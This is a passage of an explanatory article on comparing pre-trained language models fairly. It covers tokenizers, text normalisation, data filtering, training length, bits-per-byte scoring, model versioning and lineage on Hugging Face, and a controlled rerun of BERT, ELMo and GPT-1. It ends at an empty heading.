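# Comparing Pre-trained Language Models Fairly: Tokenizers, Normalisation, Data Filtering and Training Length

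## What pre-trained models are and why published ones are hard to compare

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Today's language models are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A pre-trained model, or base model, is a language model after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text by training on a very large body of ordinary writing. A second, much shorter stage called fine-tuning usually follows and adapts the weights to a job such as answering questions.

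Training in two stages saves effort. A decade ago, a researcher who wanted to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable trained a program on labelled reviews, then started from scratch for the next task. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Processing via Large Pre-Trained Language Models* (Min, Ross and colleagues, 2021) traces the shift to pre-training, which took hold in 2018. Pre-training can use ordinary text without labels, because each prediction can be checked against the next word in the text. One developer can therefore train a model on an enormous amount of text, and everyone else can start from that model.

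Anyone who starts from a pre-trained model has to choose among published ones, which usually differ in more than one way. Suppose one model scores three points higher than another on a reading test, and also has a different tokenizer, a stricter filter on its training text and twice the training. Nobody can tell from the scores which of these differences caused the gap. A confound is a difference, other than the one being studied, that could also explain the gap.

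### From raw text to saved weights

Developers make a pre-trained model by collecting text, filtering it, normalising it, splitting it into tokens, training on a set number of those tokens and saving the weights. Published models differ at every step, but the middle four do most to make them hard to compare.

The training text comes from encyclopaedias, books and, above all, the web. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that grows every month. Aßenmacher and Heumann (2020), in *On the Comparability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, point out that teams extract different amounts of text from it, so two models "trained on Common Crawl" may have little text in common.

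Data filtering determines which of the collected documents a model is trained on, but not every team describes its rules in enough detail for others to repeat them. The 1 Billion Word Benchmark does, reporting that it dropped duplicate sentences and discarded words that occurred fewer than three times. XLNet (2019) reports only removing short or low-quality pages. Filtering also affects model quality. Min and colleagues describe experiments in which a model trained on an unfiltered crawl did substantially worse than one trained on cleaned text of the same kind.

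Text normalisation changes the text that remains after filtering, before it reaches the model. For example, the software for bert-base-uncased, a version of Google's BERT, converts every letter to lower case and strips accents, so "Polish" and "polish" become the same word and "résumé" becomes "resume". The "cased" version of BERT keeps the capitals, so the two models receive different information in a task that involves picking out names.

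Next, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, the units the model reads and predicts. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Byte-pair encoding, the most common way to build a tokenizer, starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges them into a new unit, and repeats until the list of units, called the vocabulary, reaches a size the developer chose. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, and that of RoBERTa, a 2019 reworking of BERT by Facebook researchers, has about 50,000. The word "normalisation" might be one token in a larger vocabulary but two, "normal" and "isation", in a smaller one. The same book then becomes fewer tokens for one model than for the other, which changes any figure calculated per token.

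Training starts from random weights. The model predicts tokens in a batch of text, and the training software compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. This step is repeated many thousands of times. Models like OpenAI's GPT predict each token from the ones before it, while BERT and its relatives fill in blanks using the words on both sides. Training length is the total number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats, so a developer who goes through a corpus of two trillion tokens three times has trained for six trillion. Stopping after the first pass would have produced a different and probably weaker model with the same architecture, tokenizer and data.

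Finally the developer saves the weights to a file. Many save copies along the way as well, and each such copy is a checkpoint.

The word "normalisation" has a second meaning in this field. Layer normalisation takes place inside the network while it runs, and has nothing to do with capitals or accents. In its original form, it shifts and scales the list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer so that the list has an average of zero and a spread of one, then applies an adjustment learned in training. This keeps the values from growing or shrinking out of range as they pass through dozens of layers. Developers vary this kind of normalisation too. For instance, OpenAI moved it to a different place in the network between GPT and GPT-2. Anyone who reads that two models differ in "normalisation" therefore has to find out which kind differs.

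### Scores and the words for them

The basic measure of a pre-trained model is its loss, or cross-entropy: the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

A lower loss is better. If a model gives three tokens in a row the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss, the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities, is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity both depend on how the tokenizer splits the text, so researchers compare models with different tokenizers using bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. BERT's loss can't be compared with GPT's even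 if they use the same tokenizer, because filling in a blank using the text on both sides is easier than predicting the next token.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers and a rule for scoring them. GLUE, the best known around 2019, averages a model's scores on nine sets of questions about English sentences. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Training the same model twice with different seeds will give slightly different scores, even when everything else is the same.

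### The growth in published models

Developers publish their weights mainly on Hugging Face, a company whose website stores models and data for anyone to download. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed all 1.86 million models they found there. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,500 on 28 February 2026. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the company's own report put the total at 2.96 million by mid-August, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year.

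The yearly additions show the pace of growth better. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) reports 100,576 models created in 2022 and 1,145,805 in 2025. These figures understate the growth because the 2022 count includes models from earlier years. Hugging Face began recording creation dates only in March 2022 and, as Laufer and colleagues explain, gave every older model that date.

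Many of these are not language models, since the site also holds models for images, speech and robotics. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports 317,133 language models with a readable configuration file. This is a lower bound on the total number of language models, because many uploads have no such file.

Most uploaders also did not train their models from scratch. A large share of the models are fine-tuned versions of somebody else's, or quantised copies, which store each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1,922,385 models, of which 568,496, or 29.6%, name a parent model. The true share must be higher, because uploaders fill in that field themselves and an empty field does not mean that a model has no parent.

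The number of models derived from a single family depends heavily on the counting rule. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the open family of the Chinese company Alibaba, or over 200,000 if every upload with a Qwen tag is included. Constellation Research quotes a figure of 151,448 from the August report. Alibaba's own figure that month was more than 300,000, according to a company statement cited in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Qwen itself releases far fewer models. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models (usually compressed ones) on ordinary computers, and Qwen published 54 of them.

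In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) set out to follow every prominent open language model released since ChatGPT. Their list has about 1,500 entries, roughly one for every two thousand models on the site. This is only a rough guide to how many teams train from scratch, because the list leaves out obscure models and those that don't produce text, but counts many versions of the same family separately, including 66 for Qwen3. The number of separate large training efforts behind the list is probably in the hundreds at most.

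A fine-tuned or compressed model normally has the same tokenizer, pre-training data and training length as its parent, so comparing two models derived from the same parent cannot reveal the effects of those factors. Two models from different families differ in all three at once.

### The survey of 2020

Aßenmacher and Heumann, two statisticians in Munich, described the problem in January 2020, when new models were breaking the records on the main benchmarks every few months. They tabulated the architecture, size, training text, hardware and published scores of the leading models from ULMFiT (January 2018) to ALBERT (September 2019) to find out where the models differed. They did not try to measure how much each difference contributed to the scores.

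Aßenmacher and Heumann list eleven text collections, but they give the word count of six as "Unclear", and their figure for a seventh, Stories, is one that one of its makers gave on Twitter. Two collections were not available to outsiders. One was WebText, on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. The other was BooksCorpus, a greater loss because GPT, BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT all used it. It contained some 11,000 books taken from an online shop, and by 2020 its makers offered only a link to the shop. The makers counted about 985 million words in it and BERT's developers 800 million, a difference that Aßenmacher and Heumann attribute to different preparation of the text. If they are right, models "trained on BooksCorpus" did not all train on the same text.

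There was no standard way to report compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training. GPT-2's paper gave no information about it. The RoBERTa and ALBERT papers named only the hardware, while the BERT and XLNet papers also gave the number of days. Only GPT's developers calculated a standard measure, which they published in a blog post. Aßenmacher and Heumann tried to convert the rest to petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. Their estimate for the smaller BERT was either 0.96 or 2.24, because its paper does not state which generation of Google's chips was used.

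These gaps make it hard to tell why one model outscores another. The smaller BERT scored 5.5 points higher than GPT on GLUE with a similar number of parameters (110 million against 117 million). But BERT also had at least twice as much training text, so the higher score can't be credited to its architecture alone.

RoBERTa is a cleaner case because it keeps BERT's architecture exactly. It beat the larger BERT by 5.2 points on GLUE's development set, the portion whose answers are public. A version trained on roughly the text that BERT had used, 16 gigabytes against 13, still led by 3.8 points, so the lead was about 1.4 points larger with the extra text. RoBERTa also had a larger vocabulary, larger batches and a different way of choosing which words to blank out, and a reader cannot tell from the two scores how much each of these contributed to the other 3.8 points.

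Differences in how the models were tested also affected the comparison. XLNet led the larger BERT by 7.9 points on GLUE's official leaderboard, but by only 3.4 points when single models were compared on the development set. XLNet's leaderboard entry was an ensemble, which combines the answers of several trained copies. This may not explain all of the difference between the two leads, because they were measured on different questions.

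Aßenmacher and Heumann asked for a standard public corpus for everyone to pre-train on, and for a list of things that every paper should report. They also wanted researchers to replace the claim that architecture A beats architecture B with the claim that A beats B on a given task after training on a given amount and kind of text for a given length of time. They admit that their ratings of what was feasible and important to report rest on their own judgement and a handful of papers.

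### What still holds in 2026

Missing sizes are less of a problem than they were. By 2021 most well-known models had a published figure for the size of their training text, but the units varied. Min and colleagues give BERT's in tokens, RoBERTa's in gigabytes and GPT-2's in documents. They put XLNet's at 142 gigabytes, while Aßenmacher and Heumann put it at 126. Developers of large open models now mostly give a number of tokens, but these counts are not quite comparable because each developer uses its own tokenizer.

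Access to the training text has got worse. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, had annotators examine 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Up to 2022, models whose training data was both disclosed and available drew 79.3% of downloads. In 2025 they drew 39.8%, while the share for models with undisclosed data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. These figures include image and speech models and are weighted by popularity, so they describe what people use rather than what exists. Disclosure is much less common among all uploaded models, and *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* reports that 7.1% declare a training dataset. Models derived from other models are the worst documented. Laufer and colleagues found that the model card, the page describing a model, is on average about half as long for a derived model as for its parent, and that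 software appears to have written about 30% of the derived models' cards.

On compute, a reader can now make a fair estimate from parameters and training tokens, provided the developer has published both. Not all do.

A few developers now publish their whole training recipe, which is an improvement on 2020. AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026), from a research programme supported by the chip maker NVIDIA, names the Olmo models of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) as the standard. Olmo's training text, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs are all public. Other developers don't have to pre-train on Ai2's corpus, so it is not the shared benchmark that Aßenmacher and Heumann wanted. But researchers who want to change one factor and retrain can start from Olmo's documented recipe, whereas for Qwen or Llama they have only the finished weights.

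The table lists an Olmo model and four models from other families that Lambert and Brand track, with figures from the developers' model cards and technical reports. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b only in its tuned form. People tend to compare pairs like Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B because the "8B" in both names implies equal size. Alibaba trained its model on more than twice as many tokens as Meta did, but each company counted with its own tokenizer, and neither has released the training text.

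| Model (release) | Parameters | Tokenizer vocabulary | Training tokens | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba, 2025) | 8.2 billion | about 152,000 | 36 trillion | Not released; kinds of text and number of languages described |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, 2024) | 8.0 billion | about 128,000 | more than 15 trillion | Not released; described as publicly available text |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 671 billion, of which 37 billion work on any one token | about 129,000 | 14.8 trillion | Not released; make-up not described |
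| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, 2025) | 21 billion, of which 3.6 billion work on any one token | about 201,000 | No exact figure | Not released; main subjects named |
| Olmo 3 7B (Ai2, 2025) | 7 billion | about 100,000 | about 6 trillion | Released in full |

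## Choosing the question and fixing the exact model versions

Suppose a table puts Qwen3-8B a few points above Llama 3.1 8B on some benchmark. One reader wants to know which model to install. Another is planning a training run and wants to know whether Alibaba's way of making a model works better than Meta's. A third suspects that a single ingredient, such as Alibaba's tokenizer, explains the lead. These questions need different experiments, and published scores come close to answering only the first.

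### What to hold equal

A person choosing a model does not need to know why one beats another, so the candidates may differ in data, tokenizer, size, training length and anything else. They must be compared on the same job, with the same questions, scoring, and limits on memory, speed and cost. Prompt formats may also differ, because in practice the user would give each model the format its developer designed for it. The result holds only for those releases on that job.

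Comparing training recipes also requires matching their resources. A recipe is the whole set of decisions behind a model, including the text and its filtering, the tokenizer, the network design and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). Two recipes may differ in all of these, but they should get equal compute, a similar number of parameters and equal tuning effort. Qwen3-8B was trained for longer than Llama 3.1 8B, so a lead over Llama might show only that Alibaba spent more. Someone with a fixed budget needs to see both recipes run at that budget.

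To find out which component causes a gain, a researcher has to compare models that differ only in that component. Published models rarely do, so the researcher usually has to train at least two new models, as in the controlled studies of tokenizers and architectures.

### BERT, ELMo and GPT-1 under equal conditions

Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023), in *On "Scientific Debt" in NLP*, compare the usual way of presenting a new model to a drug trial in which one group takes drug A ten times a day and the other takes drug B twice a day. If drug A works better, nobody knows whether the drug or the dose caused the difference. They tested this on three models from 2018.

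ELMo used two networks of an older design that processes text one word at a time, one reading left to right and the other right to left. Its users kept the weights frozen and fed its internal values into another program. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT, was a transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and read only from left to right. BERT was a transformer too, but its new idea was masked prediction, the filling in of blanks, with about 15% of the words hidden. BERT's published GLUE score was 79.1%, against 74.4% for GPT-1 and 70.3% for ELMo. (These averages cover eight of GLUE's nine tasks, which probably explains why BERT's lead over GPT-1 is 4.7 points here and 5.5 in Aßenmacher and Heumann's survey.)

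Nityasya and colleagues retrained all three in the same code. Each run used the smaller BERT's network, with BERT's tokenizer and training text, 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books. Each lasted a million steps with the same batch size. The runs differed only in which words the network could see and which it had to predict.

They then fine-tuned every model on every task 42 times, covering every combination of seven learning rates, two batch sizes and three seeds, and sent the version that did best on the validation questions to GLUE's official test. They gave every model the same amount of tuning but let the learning rate differ between models, because a rate that suits one way of predicting words may work badly for another.

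| Model | Published score | Rerun, 1 million steps | Rerun, 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1 | 78.0 | 74.8 |
| GPT-1 (left to right) | 74.4 | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| Same network, right to left | – | 74.6 | 72.6 |
| ELMo (rerun as a variant) | 70.3 | 76.8 | – |
| One left-to-right and one right-to-left network, answers combined | – | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| Two left-to-right networks, answers combined | – | 75.6 | – |

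BERT's lead over ELMo shrank from 8.8 points to 1.2. ELMo gained 6.5 points, and BERT lost 1.1, more than half of it on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Nityasya and colleagues attribute ELMo's gain to the transformer, the larger training text and fine-tuning of the whole model. They changed all three at once, so the rerun does not show how much each contributed.

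The comparison with GPT-1 gives the cleanest estimate of how much masked prediction helps, because the two networks are the same size. BERT led by 2.6 points. The comparison with ELMo is less even because the rerun version averages the predictions of two separate networks, giving it about twice BERT's parameters. In preliminary tests, this variant scored about half a point higher than ELMo's original method. The gain does not seem to come from size alone, since two left-to-right networks together scored 75.6%, barely above one, while a left-to-right network paired with a right-to-left one scored 76.3%. Using the words on both sides helps, and masked prediction lets a single network do this.

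BERT's objective helped, but by much less than its published lead over ELMo suggested. The benefit also depended on training length. After 200,000 steps, BERT led GPT-1 by only half a point, and the pair of networks reading in opposite directions beat BERT by 1.1 points. Nityasya and colleagues attribute this to BERT getting less practice from the same text, since it learns only from the 15% of words that are hidden, while a left-to-right model learns from every word.

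The right answer in 2018 therefore depended on the question. Someone choosing a model to download should have taken BERT, since nobody had released the improved ELMo. A team limited to a short training run might have done better with two networks processing text in opposite directions. A researcher working out how much each change contributed should have credited masked prediction with between one and three points.

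These figures don't carry over to current models. The networks have about a seventieth of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, and they were trained on a few billion words, while developers now use trillions of tokens. All the text was English, and GLUE measures how well a fine-tuned model classifies sentences, not how well it writes. Nityasya and colleagues left out newer models such as RoBERTa because of the cost, and they expect the gaps to change under other settings. Still, the rerun shows that most of a well-known published gap came from factors other than the idea credited for it.

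### Do users need to know the cause?

One objection to such experiments is that most people only want a model that works. The rerun took 9,800 GPU hours, which its makers estimated was equivalent to training ten BERTs, and produced nothing that a user would install today. Users' discussions are consistent with this objection. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, classified 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Permission to download a model came up in 85 threads and benchmark scores in 12.

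The objection is right when the goal is to choose a model, although published scores may not be enough even then. In about half of those 12 threads, users reported failing to reproduce a published score. One user got 66.64 instead of the reported 68.4. Twelve threads are too few to show how common this is, but they are a reason for users to run their own tests.

Finding the cause matters because it affects how laboratories spend research money. A laboratory that attributes the 8.8-point gain to masked prediction will put its people and computers into inventing new prediction tasks, when more text and a better network would have brought most of the gain. Nityasya and colleagues give a more expensive example. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law, a formula relating a model's loss to its size and training. Developers concluded that they should use extra compute for bigger models,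 and they built ever larger ones until 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues showed in careful experiments that the amount of training text should grow as well. A smaller model trained on more text then outperformed much larger ones.

Nityasya and colleagues accept that publishing a better model before explaining it lets others use it sooner, but they want the explanation to follow promptly. Some users need it. For example, someone building a model for a language with little written text would want to know that BERT's advantage almost disappeared in the short training run, although a short run on plentiful English text only approximates that situation.

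### Fixing the exact version

A comparison is between particular files, but the model name in a results table rarely identifies them. Hugging Face stores each model in a repository, a folder whose name combines the owner and the model, such as Qwen/Qwen3-8B. The owner can replace the files at any time. Each change gets its own identifier, called a commit hash, but the standard loading software fetches the newest version unless the user requests a specific one. Two people who load the same name six months apart may therefore test different weights.

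Names and version numbers do not reliably identify a model's exact version. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied 52,227 language models and found 148 ways of naming them. For 40.87% of changes to weight files, neither the version in the name nor the documentation reflected the change. Some owners distinguish major from minor versions, but the kinds of change behind the two did not differ significantly. The safe practice is to record the commit hash, which Hugging Face's API returns along with the date of the last change (*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) takes its data from this API). The hash is essential for Olmo's intermediate checkpoints because Ai2 stores them as revisions of a single repository.

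The next thing to check is config.json, the configuration file that the software uses to build the network before loading any weights. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* reproduces this file for a small chatbot called rockchatbot. The file lists the design (GPT-2), the number of layers (12), the vocabulary size (50,257 tokens) and the model the uploader started from (Microsoft's DialoGPT-small), but not the training data or training length. Configuration files can therefore confirm that two models have the same architecture, but not that their developers trained them the same way.

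The tokenizer files need the same care. They contain the vocabulary, the merging rules and the text normalisation settings. People who fine-tune a model sometimes add tokens, so a fine-tuned model's tokenizer may differ from its parent's. Comparing the tokenizer files directly is more reliable than comparing the vocabulary sizes in the configuration files, because some developers round those sizes up to make the arithmetic faster.

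Numerical precision also matters, because it can change a model's answers. Developers usually publish weights with 16 bits per number, while quantised copies use 8, 4 or fewer. These copies can spread quickly. On the day in March 2025 that Alibaba uploaded its reasoning model QwQ-32B to Hugging Face, five quantised versions also appeared there, two from Alibaba and three from other uploaders. Many users never run the original. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups which mainly repackage other people's models, one of them for image generation, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. A repository of quantised files often holds several precisions, so the record should also include the file name.

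Base and tuned models are easy to confuse because developers follow opposite naming conventions. Meta adds "Instruct" to the name of the tuned version, so Llama-3.1-8B is the base model, while Alibaba adds "Base" to the name of the base model, so Qwen3-8B is the tuned version. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B therefore compares an untuned model with a tuned one.

A tuned model also needs its input in a particular layout, the prompt template, which marks where the user's message begins and ends. A wrong template can spoil the answers. One user in Liu and colleagues' sample wrote a template by hand and got replies as short as "28 Kilometer". The official template normally comes with the tokenizer files, but recording its name is not enough, because some templates insert today's date and so change the prompt from one day to the next. The tester should save the exact text that went into the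 model.

Finally, the record should list the model's parents and explain how its maker derived the new weights from them. Besides fine-tuning, the maker may have used an adapter, merging or distillation. An adapter leaves the parent's weights unchanged and adds a small number of new ones. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Distillation trains a model to imitate a larger one, so the new model may get its starting weights from one model and its training signal from another.

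### Family trees

These relationships form family trees. Laufer and colleagues give the example of granite-3.1, a language model from IBM with 146 recorded descendants. Its eighteen direct children are five fine-tuned models and thirteen quantised copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, have descendants, but the tree reaches five generations. Merged models have more than one parent, so they turn the tree into a network.

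Laufer and colleagues also compared the metadata of related models, such as their licences, languages and tasks. They converted each model's metadata to word counts, giving rare words more weight, and measured how similar the counts were. Members of a family were more alike than models drawn at random. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were also, on average, more alike than either was to the parent. This was unexpected because, if fine-tuning changed metadata at random, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, as siblings are two steps apart in the tree and a child is one step from its parent.

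Their explanation is that siblings change in the same direction. A base model often lists many languages, while its children tend to list only English. The task label differs in 23% of parent-child pairs and the licence in 15%, so someone comparing models can't rely on the parent's page to describe the child. The finding covers only fine-tuned models whose uploaders recorded a parent. It is also about descriptions, so two siblings with nearly identical pages may have quite different weights and scores.

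Related models do tend to have similar scores, however. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) studied about 17,500 models related to Mistral-7B. Of these, 300 had a score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to elicit false answers. They predicted each model's score by averaging the scores of its five nearest relatives in the family tree. The predictions were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 8.5 for a baseline that ignored the tree.

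Models descended from the same base model are not independent evidence. If twenty descendants of one base model beat twenty descendants of another, the result is closer to one comparison between the two base models than to twenty independent comparisons. This affects most large samples of published models. For example, the 52,227 models that Ajibode and colleagues studied came from only 299 base models.

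### Missing and wrong lineage

Uploaders often leave out a model's parent and sometimes enter the wrong one. The 2025 Hugging Face records list no parent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, although its name refers to two. They also list CogView4-6B, an image generator with six billion parameters, as a fine-tuned version of a language model with nine billion. This can't be fine-tuning in the ordinary sense, which does not remove parameters. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues that found at least one important field missing or incorrect for 96% of 1.82 million models.

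Comparing fine-tuned models without their parent models' scores can lead to the wrong conclusion about whose fine-tuning data was better. Suppose model X scores 62 and model Y scores 58, but X's parent scored 60 and Y's parent scored 55. Fine-tuning added two points to X and three to Y, so on this evidence Y's data was better.

Omitting a model's parent can also hide that two models with seemingly different recipes share a parent, and therefore the same pre-training data and contamination. If the parent was trained on a benchmark's questions, its fine-tuned descendants start from weights already trained on them.

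*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* describes a classifier that fills some of the gaps by predicting missing fields from the repository's tags and the settings in the configuration file. Fine-tuned models, for example, tend to lose general settings and gain ones for a particular task. Adding the predicted fields raised the number of traceable family lines from 31,795 to 131,788, and many models that had looked like simple merges turned out to be one step in a longer sequence. Some of the predictions will be wrong, so the larger number is better evidence of how much metadata is missing than of any one model's history.

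For a particular pair of models, the weights are better evidence of whether the two are related. Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to the original's, whereas two models trained from different random starts have no such resemblance. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, used properties of the weights to work out how more than 500 models were related, without any documentation. Anyone who suspects that two models of the same architecture are related can download both and measure the distance between their weights. This does not detect distillation, because a model can learn from another's output without inheriting any of its weights.

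### Models behind an interface

None of these checks works on a model available only through a website or a programming interface, because users cannot inspect the weights, the precision or any hidden instructions that the developer adds to the prompt. The developer can change all of these without changing the model's name, and can also withdraw the model. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003, which many published comparisons had used, in January 2024, and nobody outside the company can now repeat those tests. An open model can also disappear from its original page, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it.

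Testers can still include a model available only through an interface in a comparison meant to help users choose, as long as they date the result. They should use a dated version name if the developer offers one, record the days of testing and every setting, and save the raw answers so that others can score them again. Repeating some of the questions at the end gives a rough check on whether the model changed during testing. Comparing training recipes or finding the cause of a gain requires information about training that the interface does not provide.

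## Comparing text prediction across different tokenizers

Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, so the most direct way to compare two base models is to run both on the same passage and see which predicts it better. This requires only the probability each model gives to every token of the passage, with no questions or answer key. Anyone with a model's weights can calculate these probabilities. Companies that offer a model only through an API mostly don't return them for text the user supplies, so outsiders can rarely use this method on closed models.

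Loss and perplexity depend on how a tokenizer cuts the passage, so models with different tokenizers need bits per byte (BPB) instead.

### From token probabilities to bits per byte

A model that reads from left to right gives a probability to a whole text: the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Such products soon become too small for a computer to store, so the software adds logarithms instead:

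L = −Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

L is the total loss of the text. Natural logarithms give it in units called nats, and dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. This gives

BPB = L / (number of bytes × ln 2)

A text's byte count depends on how computers store it. In UTF-8, which nearly all web pages use, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, "é" takes two and most Chinese characters take three.

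Suppose two models with different tokenizers score the same passage of 1,000 bytes.

| | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 250 | 200 |
| Average loss per token | 2.40 nats | 2.85 nats |
| Perplexity | 11.0 | 17.3 |
| Total loss | 600 nats | 570 nats |
| Total loss in bits | 866 | 822 |
| BPB | 0.866 | 0.822 |

B's model predicted the passage better, even though A's has a much lower perplexity. B's tokens cover five bytes on average against A's four, so each prediction is harder, but its model makes fewer of them. Its total loss is 30 nats lower, which means it gave the passage a probability about ten trillion times higher. BPB also shows how well a model's predictions could compress text. A compression program that used B's predictions could store the passage in about 103 bytes, and one that used A's would need about 108.

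Converting a published loss to BPB requires the actual number of tokens in the test text. A popular rule of thumb is four bytes per token, but using it on B's loss of 2.85 nats gives a BPB of 1.03 instead of 0.822, which puts B behind A. Testers also have to add up the bits and bytes across all documents before dividing. If a 100-byte document takes 200 bits to encode and a 900-byte document takes 720, their joint BPB is 0.92, but averaging their separate BPBs of 2.0 and 0.8 gives 1.4.

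Bits per byte (BPB) can only be used to compare models on the same text. Hindi characters take three bytes each in UTF-8, so a model can have a lower BPB on Hindi than on English without predicting Hindi sentences any better.

### Several ways to build the same text

Different sequences of tokens from a vocabulary can usually spell the same text. A tokenizer always splits "normalisation" the same way, say into "normal" and "isation", but the vocabulary may also contain "norm", "al", "is" and "ation". A model that generates one token at a time could produce the word through any of these sequences, so the word's true probability is the sum of their probabilities. The usual score counts only the tokenizer's own sequence, so it is a lower bound on the true probability, and the BPB calculated from it is an upper bound on the true BPB.

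The difference is usually small, because a model is trained only on the standard split and gives the others little probability. If the standard split has a probability of 0.0100 and all the others together have 0.0001, counting them all lowers the word's loss from 6.64 bits to 6.63. Cao and Rimell argued in 2021 that testers should estimate the full sum. *Should You Marginalize over Possible Tokenizations?* (Chirkova et al., 2023) did so by sampling and found that the total loss changed by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though by more for text with long, complex words. Half a percent of A's BPB is 0.004, about a tenth of the gap between A and B.

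The correction could still matter when a model that uses tokens is compared with one that reads raw bytes and their scores are close. The byte-level model can represent a text in only one way, so its score is exact, while the other model's score is slightly too high. The correction could also matter for a model whose developer deliberately varied how text was split into tokens during training.

### Tokenizers that change the text

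Text normalisation can cause a much bigger error. If a tokenizer lower-cases its input, the model's total loss leaves out the bits needed to predict which letters the writer capitalised. Dividing that loss by the length of the original text therefore gives a BPB that is too low.

Suppose that tokenizer B in the example lower-cases its input, and that the passage has 800 letters, of which 24 are capitals. A crude way to restore the capitals is to give every letter a 3% chance of being one, whatever the context. This takes 0.194 bits per letter, or 156 bits in all, and raises B's BPB from 0.822 to 0.978, well above A's. A better method would need fewer bits, since most capitals follow a full stop or begin a name. But B's lead over A is only 43 bits, so the better method would have to use less than about 1.8 bits per capital to keep B ahead.

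Other tokenizers strip accents, merge repeated spaces or replace unusual characters with standard ones. Some replace any word they cannot build from their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, to which the model may assign a high probability however rare the word was. The tokenizers of recent models mostly alter text less. Those of GPT-2 and Llama 3 work on raw bytes and can restore any text exactly. Qwen's converts text to NFC, a standard Unicode form that stores an accented letter as one character instead of a letter followed by a separate accent. Most text on the web is already in that form, so the conversion seldom changes anything, but the tester still has to check whether it alters the test text.

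A tester can check that a tokenizer preserves text by encoding the text, decoding the tokens and comparing the result with the original byte by byte. The check should cover the whole test set, because a tokenizer may restore ordinary pages perfectly but fail on one full of mathematical symbols. Some decoding software adjusts the spaces around punctuation by default. The tester has to switch that option off, or the comparison will show differences that the tokenizer did not cause.

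If only a few documents fail, the simplest remedy is to drop them for every model. If a tokenizer alters nearly every document, the tester can train a small second model to predict the original text from the altered text, and add that model's loss to the total. The tester can also give every model the same lower-cased text. This puts models that use capitals at a disadvantage, because they saw little such text in training, so the result applies only to lower-cased text. When none of these is practical, benchmark tasks are a better way to compare the models.

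### Beginnings, endings and context

The first token of a text has nothing before it, so Llama's tokenizer adds a start token for the model to predict it from. Qwen's models have no start token, so testers either use another marker, such as the one that ends a document, or leave the first token unscored. Leaving it unscored might remove ten bits from the total. That hardly matters in a long document, but it lowers the BPB of a 100-byte message by 0.1, more than twice the gap between A and B. A fair comparison includes the bits for every byte in the denominator.

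Strictly, the probability of a complete text includes the probability that it stops there, but only some software counts an end marker in the score. Either choice is reasonable if it is the same for all models. Some programs also join documents into one long stream, so a model has to predict the start of one document from the end of another, possibly unrelated one.

Context length, the amount of earlier text that the model can see, favours tokenizers with longer tokens if it is set in tokens. A window of 2,048 tokens holds about 8,200 bytes for A and 10,200 for B, which gives B's model about a quarter more text to work from. Setting the window in bytes removes this advantage. If the software cuts long documents into separate blocks, the model predicts the first tokens of each block with almost no context. This affects tokenizers with shorter tokens more, because they produce more blocks.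 Overlapping the blocks and scoring only the later part of each one avoids this problem, provided that every token counts exactly once.

### Masked models

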